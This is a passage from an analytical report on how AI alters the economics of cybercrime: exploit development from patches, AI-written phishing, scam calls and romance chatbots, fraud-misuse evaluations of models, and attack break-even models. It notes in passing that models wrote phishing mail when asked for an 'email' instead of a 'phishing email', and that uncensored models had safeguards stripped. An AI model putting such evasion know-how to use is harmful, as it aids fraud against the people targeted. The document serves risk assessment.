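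But finding a flaw protects nobody until owners install the fix, and once the fix is published, attackers can study it to attack systems that don't have it yet. Poireault notes that Microsoft broke its own record for security updates in three consecutive monthly releases, which gives owners more to install and attackers more to study. To measure how much a fix can help an attacker, Wijayadi and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 the same 20 tasks with and without the patched program. It exploited five with the patch and two without, at a cost per success of about $126 and $366 respectively. Those numbers are small, but the agents' records also suggest that patches help attackers, since 17 of 26 successful attacks drew directly on the patch.

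AI has so far reduced the time attackers need to exploit a known flaw more than the time defenders need to get a fix to users. The successful Android exploits took a median of 14.3 hours of agents' work, against 181 days for the fixes to reach phones. Much of that delay comes from passing a fix between organisations, testing it and releasing it, and a model that is better at finding flaws does little to speed up these steps. Some vendors are changing the process. Mozilla has moved Firefox's small updates from monthly to roughly weekly, according to Xiao and colleagues. Shehada and Qian suggest that maintainers use automated exploit-writing to learn which Linux fixes are urgent for Android, since only three of the 17 flaws they exploited had appeared in Android's security bulletins.

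The attackers' advantage has not yet produced a surge in exploitation. Christiaan Beek of Rapid7 told Pogorelec that AI has caused an explosion in the discovery of flaws but not in attacks, and that only 8% of the threat reports his company tracked described AI as part of an operation. That figure probably understates the use of AI, because an exploit written by a model can look the same as one written by a person. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI was measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation.

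The number of exploited flaws is better evidence, because counting them doesn't require detecting the use of AI. Rapid7 counted 43 in the third quarter of 2026, compared with an average of about 37 a quarter in 2025, though the comparison holds only if it counted them the same way. That is a modest rise for a period in which models improved enormously. The rise may have been modest because writing exploits was not the main limit on criminals, or because they have been slow to adopt the best models. Poireault reports that Moody's expects two of the present barriers, computing costs and restricted access to leading models, to be temporary.

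## Measuring how often AI-run phishing and scams succeed

To learn how often a phishing email or scam call works, researchers have to try it on people, whereas they can test a software exploit on a copy of the program it attacks. For ethical reasons they stop before anyone loses money, and most studies count only how many people click a link. An assessor who treats every click as a theft will overstate the success rate many times over.

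### From message to payment

The table follows an invented campaign of 10,000 phishing emails.

| Outcome | Number | Why the others drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Message delivered | 9,000 | A filter blocks it, or the address no longer works |
| Message opened | 4,000 | The subject line doesn't interest them |
| Link clicked | 900 | They doubt the sender or don't want what the email offers |
| Password entered | 200 | The web page looks wrong, or the request makes them suspicious |
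| Money lost | 20 | A second login check stops the thief, or the bank refuses the payment |

Recipients click on 10% of delivered emails, but only 0.2% of sent emails lead to a theft. After delivery, more than half of the remaining people drop out at each step, because each step requires more of them than the last and gives them or their bank another chance to notice the fraud.

Which step counts as success depends on the attacker's aim. A thief who wants someone's savings needs a payment, while an attacker trying to enter a company's network may need only one password. If 2% of emails produce a password, as in the invented campaign, and employees react independently, an attacker who emails 200 employees has about a 98% chance of getting at least one password.

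Experimenters can safely measure how many phishing targets enter their passwords. For *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024), a university's security team sent simulated phishing emails to 9,129 employees and recorded who opened the message, who clicked and who entered login details. The system did not save the passwords, and it sent anyone who entered one straight to a warning page.

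### Clicks on AI-written emails

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen et al., 2024) compared four kinds of email on 101 volunteers recruited through universities. One group received ordinary spam, and another received an invitation, written by human experts, to join a research project. For the other two groups, an AI tool searched the web for information about each person and wrote them an individual email. In one of these two groups, a human could correct the emails.

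The largest trial of personalised AI phishing, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026), tested 7,741 employees of a German university. The team used small models on their own hardware to look up employees from their email addresses and write them personalised emails. For comparison, a senior researcher wrote 100 personalised emails by hand, spending seven minutes on each.

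| Type of email | Click rate, Heiding and colleagues | Click rate, Czybik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 12% | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | Not tested | 3.7% |
| Targeted, written by a person | 54% | 24.2% |
| Personalised by AI | 54% | 10.4% |
| Personalised by AI, with human corrections | 56% | Not tested |

Czybik and colleagues report a rate of 10.0% for the AI-personalised emails as a share of emails sent, but their other rates are shares of emails delivered. The table gives all rates for their trial as shares of emails delivered.

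The 54% figure is a poor estimate of how often the general public would click. Each group had only about 25 people, so the 95% confidence interval for the AI emails runs from about 35% to 71%. The volunteers had also told the researchers their field of work and agreed to receive targeted marketing emails, so a message about their research would not have seemed out of place. The German university, by contrast, trained its staff regularly and warned them of the phishing exercise a week beforehand. Its lower click rates therefore don't show that AI phishing became less effective between 2024 and 2026.

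The 54% click rate comes from a single trial, which may look like two because it was published more than once. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) is the journal version, published in June.

Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalisation almost tripled the click rate, but this probably overstates its effect. Everyone who received a personalised email had information about them online, while most recipients of generic emails had none. The team also sent generic emails to 600 people who had public information, and about 5.9% of them clicked. The click rate for personalised emails was about 1.8 times as high. Personalisation made little difference for people with the most information online. Among them, 6.3% of those sent personalised emails clicked, compared with 5% to 6% of those sent generic ones. When given a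 long profile, the models tended to paraphrase it and lose the details that made the message personal.

The AI emails were still much cheaper per click than the researcher's handwritten ones. At 3 cents an email, they cost about 30 cents per click. The handwritten emails got clicks more than twice as often but took about 29 minutes of labour per click, or $2.60 at the Russian average wage that Heiding and colleagues use in their cost analysis.

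#### What the cost analysis assumes

Heiding and colleagues had no data on what happens after a click, so they used a marketing figure, the share of website visitors who become customers, with low, middle and high values of 0.6%, 2.35% and 7.9%. With a 54% click rate, between 0.3% and 4.3% of emails would then lead to a payment. They also assumed that each payment brings in $136, that each email costs five cents and takes a minute of human time, and that the AI tool costs $16,120 to develop. An attacker paying Russian wages would break even after 54,123 emails at the low value, 10,213 at the middle and 2,859 at the high.

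These results are very sensitive to the click rate. At 10%, the attacker would need to send about 90,000 emails to break even in the middle case. In the low case, each email would bring in 8 cents and cost 14, so the attacker would lose money however many they sent. The estimate that AI makes phishing up to 50 times more profitable depends on the same assumptions, and it leaves out the work of turning a click into money.

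#### Older people

For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025), Heiding and Lermen worked with the news agency Reuters to test AI-written emails on 108 volunteers from two seniors' organisations in California. Each person received one to three emails, and 12 people clicked. That is 11% of the people but 4.5% of the 268 emails, so an assessor who counts attempts should use the lower figure.

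Heiding and Lermen call these 12 people "compromised", but the 12 had only clicked a link. One of them, an 85-year-old retired physician, said in an interview that he had nearly lost money in a real scam, but his bank had declined the transaction. The study had no comparison group that received ordinary phishing emails, so it can't show whether AI made the volunteers more likely to click. It is also weak evidence about which models write the best phishing emails. Eight of 91 emails from Meta's models worked, compared with none of 33 from OpenAI's, but if OpenAI's emails were as effective as Meta's, there would still be about a 5% chance that all 33 would fail.

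#### Surveys of what people say they would do

Some researchers avoid deceiving anyone by asking people to rate emails they know are fake. Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, had 180 US workers rate emails that GPT-4o had written about their own jobs. Each added level of personal detail raised the odds of someone saying they would click by 28%, although wrong or vague details made people suspicious. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) also measured how suspicious AI-written emails seemed, because testing them on the people they targeted would raise serious ethical concerns. Such surveys can help show which details make an email convincing, but not how often it would succeed, because people behave differently when they are looking for signs of phishing than when they are going through their inbox.

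### Phone calls and long conversations

The trials of AI phone calls and romance scams measured more than whether people clicked a link, but under much more artificial conditions. For *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) built a system that makes scam calls using a language model and a synthetic voice. They paid 240 people to each play a secretary at a fictional company and answer three calls, one of which was an attempt to obtain a made-up secret (a password, a social security number or the chief executive's phone number).

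Overall, 52% of participants gave away the secret. The share was 77% among those told only to act professionally and 33% among those warned that criminals had already targeted the company by phone. A scam call cost 39 cents on average, so the cost per success ranged from 50 cents to $1.16.

The success rate per call would probably be far lower than 52% in real life. The participants had nothing of their own to lose and had agreed to take the calls, and the researchers excluded anyone who let a call go to an answering machine. An assessor would need to multiply the 52% by the share of people who answer calls from strangers, then lower the result further because people care more about real secrets.

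Getting better at recognising synthetic voices may not protect people from scams. After the researchers revealed that the callers were AI, 82% of participants said they had realised this at once or after a few exchanges. Since 52% gave away the secret, at least a third of all participants must have done so despite recognising the AI. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) examines how people perceive synthetic voices in scam calls, but its recognition rates don't measure how often scams succeed, because people who recognise an AI caller may still comply.

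The best evidence on romance scams is a week-long experiment by Gressel and colleagues. Each volunteer texted with two partners, believing both were human, but one was an AI agent. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Of the 22 volunteers who finished, ten (46%) installed it for the AI and four (18%) for the human.

The AI also earned significantly higher trust scores, which supports the conclusion that it can build the trust a scam needs. The size of its advantage is much less certain. The human partners had only six hours of training, far less experience than a professional scammer, and the two partners recommended different apps. The 46% figure has a confidence interval of about 27% to 65%. It covers only people who agreed to chat for at least 15 minutes a day and did so for a week, whereas most strangers who get a scammer's opening message would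 never reply. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than sending someone your savings.

### The UK AI Security Institute's fraud tests

The UK AI Security Institute tested how much a model would help a fraudster who asked for advice. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) reports 20,088 tests on 14 models, covering romance scams, impersonation of chief executives and identity theft. Each scenario had 12 requests, two for each stage of the crime, from planning to avoiding detection and reaching more victims. The user stated a criminal purpose in half of the scenarios and disguised it in the other half, for example as security research.

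A separate AI model graded every response from 1 to 6 for "actionability", meaning how directly a criminal could use it. A refusal scored 1, generic information 2, a draft that needed more work 3, and material ready for use 4. Grades 5 and 6 were for tools that could carry out tasks themselves. 88.5% of responses scored 1 or 2, and only 5.6% scored 4 or more. On a second scale, 67.5% of responses offered nothing beyond what experts thought a basic web search would find, though the team did not run the searches.

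These scores measure how useful the text would be to a fraudster. The team did not test whether the text would deceive anyone, how many victims a model could handle or what an attack would cost. Some requests were for advice on reaching more victims, but the team scored only how useful the advice was. The tests left out voice, images and video, which feature in much of the reported AI fraud. They also left out agents that can act on a user's behalf, according to MLex's *UK testing finds text-based AI models offer little help for fraud, cybercrime* (2026). The team tested models from 2025 or earlier and tried only simple ways around their safeguards.

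#### Safety training and capability

The AI Security Institute's summary, *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, concludes, "Safety alignment, not capability level, determines misuse risk." The main evidence is that two "uncensored" open-weight models, which other developers had retrained to stop refusing, were far more helpful than most. Of their responses, 22.5% scored 4 or more for actionability. One of the two, a version of Llama 3.1 with only 8 billion parameters, had the highest average actionability of all the models, ahead of far more capable ones such as Claude Sonnet 4.5. Larger and newer models did not score consistently higher.

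This is good evidence that safety training strongly affects how much help an unskilled criminal gets from a chatbot, but much weaker evidence that capability doesn't matter. A model that refuses scores 1 regardless of what it could have written, so the test can't show how dangerous a capable model would be without its safeguards. Among models that can reason before answering, Mai and colleagues found that responses with more reasoning gave more help. Capability also seems to affect how well the finished emails work. Heiding and colleagues judged that 71% of their AI-written emails needed no editing, compared with 25% of emails from a year earlier.

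The summary also attributes the most useful responses almost entirely to open-weight models with weakened or removed safeguards, but the paper's figures don't clearly support this. The two uncensored models made up about two of the 30 model settings tested. If each setting had the same number of tests, they produced only about a quarter of the responses that scored 4 or more. The rest came from models that nobody had deliberately uncensored, so an assessor shouldn't assume that ordinary safeguards stop nearly all of this help.

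### How low scores and high click rates can both be right

The Institute's results suggest that models give fraudsters little help, and the phishing trials suggest that AI-written emails work on many people. These findings can both be true because the Institute measured how often a model gives useful help when asked, whereas the trials began once the researchers already had their emails. Refusals therefore did not affect the click rates.

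Multiplying the two rates together would be a mistake, because an attacker who finds a wording that works can reuse it for thousands of victims. If one request in 18 produces usable material, finding that wording may take 18 tries. Heiding and colleagues found that most models would write their emails when asked for an "email" instead of a "phishing email". Attackers can also choose the most cooperative model, so the average across 14 models understates the help available to them.

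A convincing email also doesn't require the specialised knowledge that earned high marks in the Institute's tests. The invitation human experts wrote for Heiding and colleagues contained nothing secret or technical, and about half of its recipients clicked. A model can therefore save a fraudster hours of writing even if it adds little to what they know.

An assessor can use the Institute's method to check whether a model's safeguards hinder an unskilled user, and can use the trials to estimate what happens once an attacker has the messages. For an open-weight model, the assessor should assume that someone will remove the safeguards.

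### Choosing a success rate for an assessment

The best starting point is a trial that sent similar messages to people like the expected victims. For a campaign against the staff of a large organisation, the German trial is a better match than the one on university volunteers, though its emails were mostly about academic matters. For older people, the California figure of 4.5% per email is more suitable, but it comes from members of two local groups and may not hold elsewhere.

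Consent can bias a trial in either direction. Volunteers who expect interesting emails may click more, while people who expect a phishing test may click less. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) had a better design. A company sent simulated phishing emails over 15 months to 14,733 employees, who knew that it sometimes ran such exercises but did not know about the study. When a trial lacks a comparison of this kind, the assessor can widen the range in the likely direction of the bias, which is upwards for the German trial.

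People may learn to recognise a new kind of scam, so a success rate measured when it is new may be too high for later years, unless attackers improve their messages at the same pace. At the German university, 4.1% of staff clicked on a fake password-reset email, compared with 5.3% and 7.0% in similar exercises in 2024. Czybik and colleagues suggest that staff had become more aware, but also that more of them may have been on holiday or had inactive accounts. In the phone experiment, explicit warnings cut disclosures by more than half.

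Most trials avoid spam filters, so the assessor needs to allow for filtering separately. Heiding and colleagues rewrote their spam email until every email program they tested accepted it, and the German university set its filter to let the simulated attacks through. Czybik and colleagues found that the filter would have flagged only one of 3,949 emails. This suggests that filters are poor at recognising individually written messages by their content, but they could still block a large campaign that reuses the same senders. If a trial's click rate is a share of emails sent, it already accounts for failed deliveries, so the assessor shouldn't subtract them again.

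The table combines these steps for a hypothetical campaign of AI-personalised emails to an organisation's staff.

| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of emails delivered | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| Share of delivered emails clicked | 4% | 10% | 20% |
| Share of clicks that lead to a payment | 0.6% | 2.35% | 7.9% |
| Success rate per email sent | 0.012% | 0.19% | 1.5% |

The delivery rates are assumptions. The low click rate is close to that of the generic emails in the German trial, and the high one allows for newer models that write almost as well as the human researcher. The payment rates are the marketing figures that Heiding and colleagues borrowed.

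To find out how much personalisation adds to the success rate, the assessor should repeat the calculation for generic emails. If the click rate were 5.9%, as it was for comparable staff, and the other middle values stayed the same, the success rate would be 0.11%, so personalisation adds about 0.08 percentage points. This assumes that people who click on a generic email are as likely to pay as people who click on a personalised one, which none of these trials tested.

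The high estimate is 125 times the low one. That range is probably too wide, since all three rates are unlikely to be at their lowest or highest together, but a single figure would hide how uncertain the payment rate is. It varies 13-fold, compared with fivefold for clicks and about twofold for delivery. Records from banks that can trace stolen money back to a phishing email would therefore narrow the estimate more than another trial that counts clicks.

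## Working out which targets become worth attacking

An attacker who wants money has a reason to go after a target only if the expected return is greater than the cost of trying:

success rate × value of the target > cost of an attempt

At a 2% success rate, an attack that costs $40 per attempt is profitable only against targets from which the attacker would take more than $2,000. If an attempt costs 20 cents, this break-even value drops to $10. The break-even value equals the expected cost per success, so an assessor who has measured that cost doesn't need to work out the break-even value separately.

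The extra harm depends on how many targets lie between the old and new break-even points and how much those targets could lose. In one hypothetical population, poorer targets are far more common than rich ones.

| Value of each target | Number of targets | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 10 | $1 million |
| $10,000 | 100 | $1 million |
| $1,000 | 1,000 | $1 million |
| $100 | 10,000 | $1 million |

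At $40 an attempt, only the 110 richest targets are worth attacking, and a 2% success rate produces about two victims and $40,000 in losses. At 20 cents, all 11,110 are worth attacking, and the same success rate produces about 222 victims and $80,000 in losses. The number of victims rises a hundredfold while losses only double. An assessor who multiplied the new number of victims by the old average loss would overstate total losses by a factor of about 50.

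For software flaws, the number of users matters as well, because an attacker pays for an exploit once and can use it on everyone who has the program:

victims needed = development cost ÷ profit per victim

An exploit that costs $50,000 to develop and earns $5 per victim breaks even at 10,000 victims, while one that costs $500 breaks even at 100. If the attack reaches only a tenth of a program's users, the program must have 100,000 users in the first case and 1,000 in the second.

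### Breadth, depth and the people who escape

In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley tried to explain why most internet users escape harm even though they neglect basic security. He distinguished scalable attacks, whose cost hardly depends on how many people they reach, from targeted attacks, which take effort for each person. A targeted attacker reaches far fewer people, so must choose unusually valuable ones. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Florêncio and Herley give the example that knowing a dog's name may occasionally get an attacker into a bank account, but finding out the names of a million users' dogs costs far more than the information is worth.

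Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, worked out when it pays to attack everyone. If *C* is the cost of an attack, *G* the net gain from a viable target (someone who would end up paying) and *d* the share of people who are viable, the condition is:

*d* > *C* ÷ (*G* + *C*)

If 1% of people are viable targets, the net gain *G* from each one has to exceed 99 times the cost *C* of an attack for attacking everyone to be profitable. The victim loses *G* + *C*, so this is the same break-even rule with *d* as the success rate.

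When attacking everyone would lose money, attackers have to pick likely victims from visible signs such as job or address. A wider net catches more viable targets but also more people who will never pay. The attacker should widen it until the extra share of viable targets, divided by the extra share of everyone else, falls to:

[(1 − *d*) ÷ *d*] × (*C* ÷ *G*)

In Herley's example, *G* is nine times *C*, and the attacker can tell a viable target from a non-viable one 90% of the time. If one person in ten is viable, the attacker does best by attacking 82% of the viable targets. If only one in 100 is viable, the attacker does best by attacking 34% of them, because finding the rest would cost too much.

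Cheaper attacks undo this protection. The table shows the effect of cutting the cost of an attack to a tenth when one person in 100 is viable and victims' losses stay the same.

| | Original cost | A tenth of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Viable targets attacked | 34% | 82% |
| Whole population attacked | 1.6% | 19% |
| Whole population that loses money | 0.34% | 0.82% |
| Success rate per attack | 21% | 4.3% |

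The number of victims more than doubles even though the success rate falls by about four-fifths. A falling success rate can therefore mean that attackers have started to target people they used to ignore, so an assessor shouldn't take it as a sign that the danger is shrinking.

Lower costs also mean attackers can survive a longer run of failures. A run of 1,000 failures costs $20,000 at Herley's example price of $20 per attack, enough to ruin a small operator, but only $200 at 20 cents per attack.

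### Why a crude scam message can be rational

Herley found that 51% of the scam emails catalogued on one website mentioned Nigeria and another 34% mentioned other West African countries, although the Nigerian scam story had become a joke. He argues that sending the email costs almost nothing, while corresponding with the people who reply takes hours. An absurd story puts off those who would later realise it was a scam, so the scammer spends time only on the most gullible.

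Suppose a scammer can send either a crude message or a plausible one, and each person who pays loses $500.

| | Crude message | Plausible message |
|---|---|---|
| People who reply | 100 | 2,000 |
| People who pay | 20 | 60 |
| Profit if each conversation costs $20 | $8,000 | −$10,000 |
| Profit if each conversation costs 20 cents | $9,980 | $29,600 |

With human labour, the plausible message loses money even though it brings in three times as many victims. Once a model can hold the conversations, the plausible message becomes the better choice. Schneier and Raghavan (2023) predicted this change in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, arguing that far more people would fall for a subtle, adaptable scammer than for a supposed Nigerian prince. In the Complex Systems podcast episode *LLMs and the economics of Evil, Inc., with Manish Goregaokar*, Goregaokar makes a similar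 point about people who feel safe because they would never fall for a crude scam.

Herley's theory fits the emails, but Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that he had no data on which messages succeed. Most Nigerian emails might come from poorly funded beginners who copy a familiar format and rarely make money. Cheap AI would probably lead to better-written scams under either explanation, so their appearance wouldn't show that Herley was right. To test his theory, an assessor would need to know how many replies and payments each kind of message gets.

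### Carlini and colleagues' tests

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, argued that language models could give attackers breadth and depth at once. They used a simple model of a criminal's profit:

value of an attack = profit per victim × number of victims − cost of finding the flaw and developing the exploit

An exploit for a program with 10,000 users probably costs less than one for a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times less. Attackers have therefore concentrated on popular software and used the same method, such as encrypting files for ransom, on every victim. A model could make more targets worth attacking by finding flaws in obscure programs cheaply, or by working out what each victim would pay most to protect.

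#### Searching mailboxes

To test the second idea, the team used about half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the collapsed US energy company. Searching them with a conventional tool for detecting sensitive data cost $1.50. The tool found slightly more than 300 passwords, and just under 70% of the items it flagged were real. A language model found more than 600, and over 95% of the items it flagged were real, but even the cheapest models cost $60 to $100. The team calculated that the language model was more profitable if a password was worth more than 40 cents, assuming that removing false alarms by hand cost nothing. People emailed passwords more often in Enron's day, so a modern mailbox would probably yield fewer.

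The researchers also asked models to describe each employee's relationships. Claude 3.5 Sonnet combined clues from many messages to correctly identify a man who was having an affair with a colleague. It was the only model that did this reliably, and running it on the whole collection would have cost several thousand dollars.

When the team translated 1,000 of the documents, the number of passwords the model found changed by no more than 6%. The conventional tool's count fell from roughly 330 in English to 233 in Japanese and 21 in Arabic, Bengali and Mandarin.

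#### Flaws in obscure browser extensions

For the other idea, the team gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the code of 200 Chrome extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. The model reported flaws in 54. The researchers checked these by hand and confirmed 19, three of high severity and 16 of medium severity. Running the model cost $270, or $1.35 per extension and $90 per high-severity flaw.

Carlini and colleagues judged such attacks very unlikely to be profitable at the time. They noted that companies with millions of users paid researchers an average of only $501 for reporting a flaw of the same type. If a flaw that affects a million people is worth $501, one that affects 1,000 is worth about 50 cents at the same rate. But a reward for reporting a flaw is a poor measure of what a thief could earn from it, so the comparison doesn't establish whether such attacks would be profitable.

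The break-even formula gives a closer result. The $90 leaves out the labour of checking the reports, which the model could not do itself. At an assumed $15 per report, checking adds $810 and brings the cost of each high-severity flaw to $360. An attacker who makes $5 per victim would need 72 victims, or at least 7% of an extension's users. That is difficult but conceivable for flaws that work only if the user visits a particular page or clicks on something.

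### The same attacks at 2026 prices

The 45-fold price gap between Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on the UK AI Security Institute's short hacking tasks gives a rough idea of how far the price has fallen. In spring 2026, Anthropic charged $5 per million input tokens for its Opus models (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026, *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*), compared with about $3 for the model that Carlini and colleagues used. DeepSeek V4-Pro would therefore be about 27 times cheaper than their model, which would cut the bill for 200 extensions from $270 to $10.

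Models also raise fewer false alarms. Only 35% of the reports in the extension test were correct. For RepoAudit, an AI system for auditing code, 78.4% were correct, at about $2.54 per project, according to *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026). In October 2026, 94.5% of the reports from a system using DeepSeek V4 Pro on one company's code were correct, according to *SoK*, a review of AI in vulnerability research by Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026). They also found that AI agents, including ones built on open-weight models, can now confirm flaws as precisely as an expert, without human help.

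The table assumes that a new model would find the same 19 flaws with 94.5% precision. The checking costs are invented.

| | 2025 model, human checks | 2026 model, human checks | 2026 model, automated checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model cost for 200 extensions | $270 | $10 | $10 |
| Reports to check | 54 | 20 | 20 |
| Cost of checking a report | $15 | $15 | $1 |
| Cost per high-severity flaw | $360 | $103 | $10 |
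| Victims needed at $5 each | 72 | 21 | 2 |

Most of the remaining cost in the middle column is human labour, so further price cuts would matter little unless the model also did the checking. Developing the exploit would cost extra, possibly hundreds of dollars or more for hard targets. Even so, an assessor should no longer rely on the 2025 conclusion that these attacks are unprofitable.

Blackmail follows a similar pattern. If "several thousand dollars" means $3,000, searching the 150 Enron mailboxes for secrets cost $20 each, and a 27-fold saving would cut that to about 74 cents. If the search found one usable secret, the cost per secret would fall from $3,000 to about $111. The attacker would still have to get into the mailboxes and find a victim willing to pay.

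#### A measured break-even point

Smart contracts allow a more direct test, because these blockchain programs hold money that a thief can take by exploiting a flaw. In October 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues, working in an Anthropic research programme, used a simulated blockchain to run GPT-5 once on each of 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. The model found two exploitable contracts, worth $3,694 in total, and the runs cost $3,476.

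The average run cost $1.22 and the average exploit brought in $1,847. By the break-even rule, searching pays if more than one contract in about 1,514 is exploitable. The actual rate was one in 1,425, so the search barely made a profit. One contract accounted for about $2,500 of the revenue, and without it the search would have lost more than $2,000.

But costs were already falling. Over four generations of Claude models, the number of tokens needed for a successful exploit dropped by a median of 70%. If the cost of the whole search fell as much, finding an exploitable contract would cost about $520 instead of $1,738, and many contracts that hold too little money to be worth robbing at the higher cost would become targets.

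### Who enters the victim pool

Small firms are likely to be among the new targets. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) describes a prototype in which a language model runs an extortion attack from start to finish for less than a dollar in model use. At the time, gangs favoured prominent targets and received average payments of more than $2 million. The paper argues that the low cost could make it profitable to attack victims once too small to bother with. However, the cost estimate excludes breaking in and collecting the ransom, and the prototype doesn't show that gangs have changed their targets.

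Ordinary individuals become worth researching when a model can read their messages for cents. People who speak less common languages are no longer protected by scammers being unable to write to them or search their files, though the Enron translations covered only widely spoken languages. Users of obscure software may also be left with flaws that nobody fixes. Carlini and colleagues reported each flaw they confirmed in an extension to its developer, and only one developer replied.

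The 2026 records compiled by Lbath and colleagues show more people finding flaws but give no evidence that attackers have moved to smaller targets. From January to October, published records credited 10,326 different finders, up from 3,987 a year earlier, and 70% of the credits went to people or organisations never credited before. Yet the time from disclosure to attack had not noticeably shortened, and no source attributed a measurable share of break-ins to AI agents. These records are poorly suited to detecting a shift towards obscure software. The US government's catalogue of exploited flaws lists a flaw only after reliable evidence of an attack, and thefts from a few hundred users of a little-known extension might never leave such evidence.

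Attackers may now be breaking in through software flaws more often. Pesoli and colleagues cite Verizon's 2025 figure that 20% of breaches began this way, while *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) puts the share at about 31%. The two figures may come from different data, and neither is broken down by the size of the victim.

Four days after the AI found a flaw in one of the smart contracts, a real attacker used the same flaw to take about $1,000. This is a small piece of direct evidence that somebody considered a target of that size worth attacking, though it is not known whether the attacker used AI. To establish a wider shift in which targets are attacked, an assessor would need counts of victims by company size, language and software over several years, adjusted for how often each group reports attacks.

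### Reasons attackers may stay away

A target can pass the break-even test on paper and still not be worth attacking, because breaking in doesn't by itself produce money. If each success costs extra to turn into cash, the formula becomes:

break-even value = (cost of an attempt ÷ success rate) + cost of cashing out

If cashing out costs $100 per success, the break-even point rises only from $2,000 to $2,100 for the $40 attempt, but from $10 to $110 for the 20-cent attempt. Cashing out then accounts for most of the 20-cent attempt's break-even point, so cheaper AI can barely lower it further. Herley's *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* gives a price of $100 to $180 per thousand for hacked home computers in rich countries, or at most 18 cents each. That price is old, but it shows how little access can be worth to someone with no good way to exploit it.

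Carlini and colleagues would reply that models can help with this step too. In one of their tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a bank's website to send $500, with about $3 worth of tokens. But the bank normally asks for a second confirmation before paying a new recipient, which would probably have stopped a real thief.

Attackers may also prefer methods they know. Pesoli and colleagues point out that stolen passwords, known flaws and deception can all be cheaper than developing a new exploit, so a fall in the cost of finding flaws doesn't automatically lead to more attacks. A new method has to earn more than it costs and more than the old method earns. New targets must also compete with existing ones when the attacker's capacity is limited. A gang that can take only 60 payments a day will ignore someone with $15 to lose while it has richer targets, even if robbing that person would be profitable.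 Smaller targets become attractive once the gang has spare capacity or a competitor takes the rich ones.

The best reason to doubt that falling costs will favour attackers is that defence gets cheaper too. An attacker had to spend $1,738 on AI checks to find one exploitable smart contract among many, while a contract's owner could run the same check on it for about $1.22. One check may miss a flaw, but the owner could repeat it a hundred times for $122. Lbath and colleagues found signs that owners are using this advantage. The number of flaws that vendors and projects published in their own software rose 2.8-fold in 2026, while the number published by third parties rose 1.6-fold.

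The owners of obscure software are the least likely to benefit, because somebody still has to run the check and release a fix. Lbath and colleagues examined programmes that used AI systems and older automated tools to report flaws in bulk to outside maintainers. Only 5% to 26% of the reported flaws were fixed. If an extension has been abandoned, nobody will read the report. There is also no equivalent of a software fix for a person who receives a convincing scam message.

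## Assessing swatting, hoax threats and harassment

The break-even rule gives little guidance on swatting, because a false emergency report that sends armed police to someone's address earns the caller very little. The Week (2024) describes a swatter named Barriss who charged about $10 a call and enjoyed what he called "online power". He received 20 years in prison after one of his hoaxes led to a man's death.

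A rough condition for making a hoax call is:

fee + enjoyment and status > effort + chance of punishment × severity of punishment

The fee is often the least important factor in a swatter's decision. Alan Filion, a Californian teenager, made more than 375 hoax and threat calls between August 2022 and January 2024, according to the Justice Department's *California Teenager Sentenced to 48 Months in Prison for Nationwide Swatting Spree*. He advertised calls at $50 to $75, and his sentence works out at about four days in prison per call. Few people would risk that for the money alone, so he must have valued something else or expected to escape. In a later case, prosecutors suggested that swatters often want to harass rivals or impress their online communities, and that they believe nobody will catch them, according to the Justice Department's *Charges Announced Against Member of Online Cybercriminal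 Group "Purgatory"*.

An assessor therefore needs to ask whether AI reduces callers' effort or fear of arrest, and then measure the harm the calls do to other people. Sellers' own figures are unreliable. Fox 29's *Online group responsible for hoax active shooter calls at US universities* repeats a claim by the group Purgatory that it had earned about $100,000 in less than two weeks, starting August 21, 2025. Even at the group's highest advertised price of $95, that would require more than 1,000 paid calls, but analysts linked the group to about ten universities.

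### Hoax campaigns without AI voices

One person with an internet phone account could already make many calls in 2022. NPR's *Those fake active shooter calls to schools?* analysed the log of a number used for a series of bomb hoaxes that spring. The caller reached 125 places, sometimes with only four seconds between calls. On the three busiest days, the caller dialled for six to eight hours and averaged at least 87 calls a day, or one every four to six minutes. The caller sounded like an adult man with a North African accent, and nothing in the records points to AI.

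That autumn, false reports of shootings reached 182 schools in 28 states in under six weeks. NPR found the voice and story similar to those in the spring hoaxes but did not establish that the same person was responsible.

Filion, who used a synthesized voice for most of the calls he published, averaged about 22 calls a month. The spring caller reached 80 places in one day. A synthetic voice was evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for a high volume of calls.

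The best-known wave of 2025 also seems to have relied on human callers. Purgatory very likely targeted at least ten US universities between August 21 and 25, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Information Sharing Following College Active Shooter Reports*. The callers phoned over the internet, reused a script and played gunshot sounds. GPAHE, a US group that monitors extremism, listened as a Purgatory member made further calls while others in the chat laughed. Neither account mentions an AI voice.

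### What a synthetic voice adds

With internet telephony and number spoofing, which makes a call appear to come from another number, swatters could already do much of what people now attribute to AI.

| Feature of the hoax | Available without AI | What an AI voice could add |
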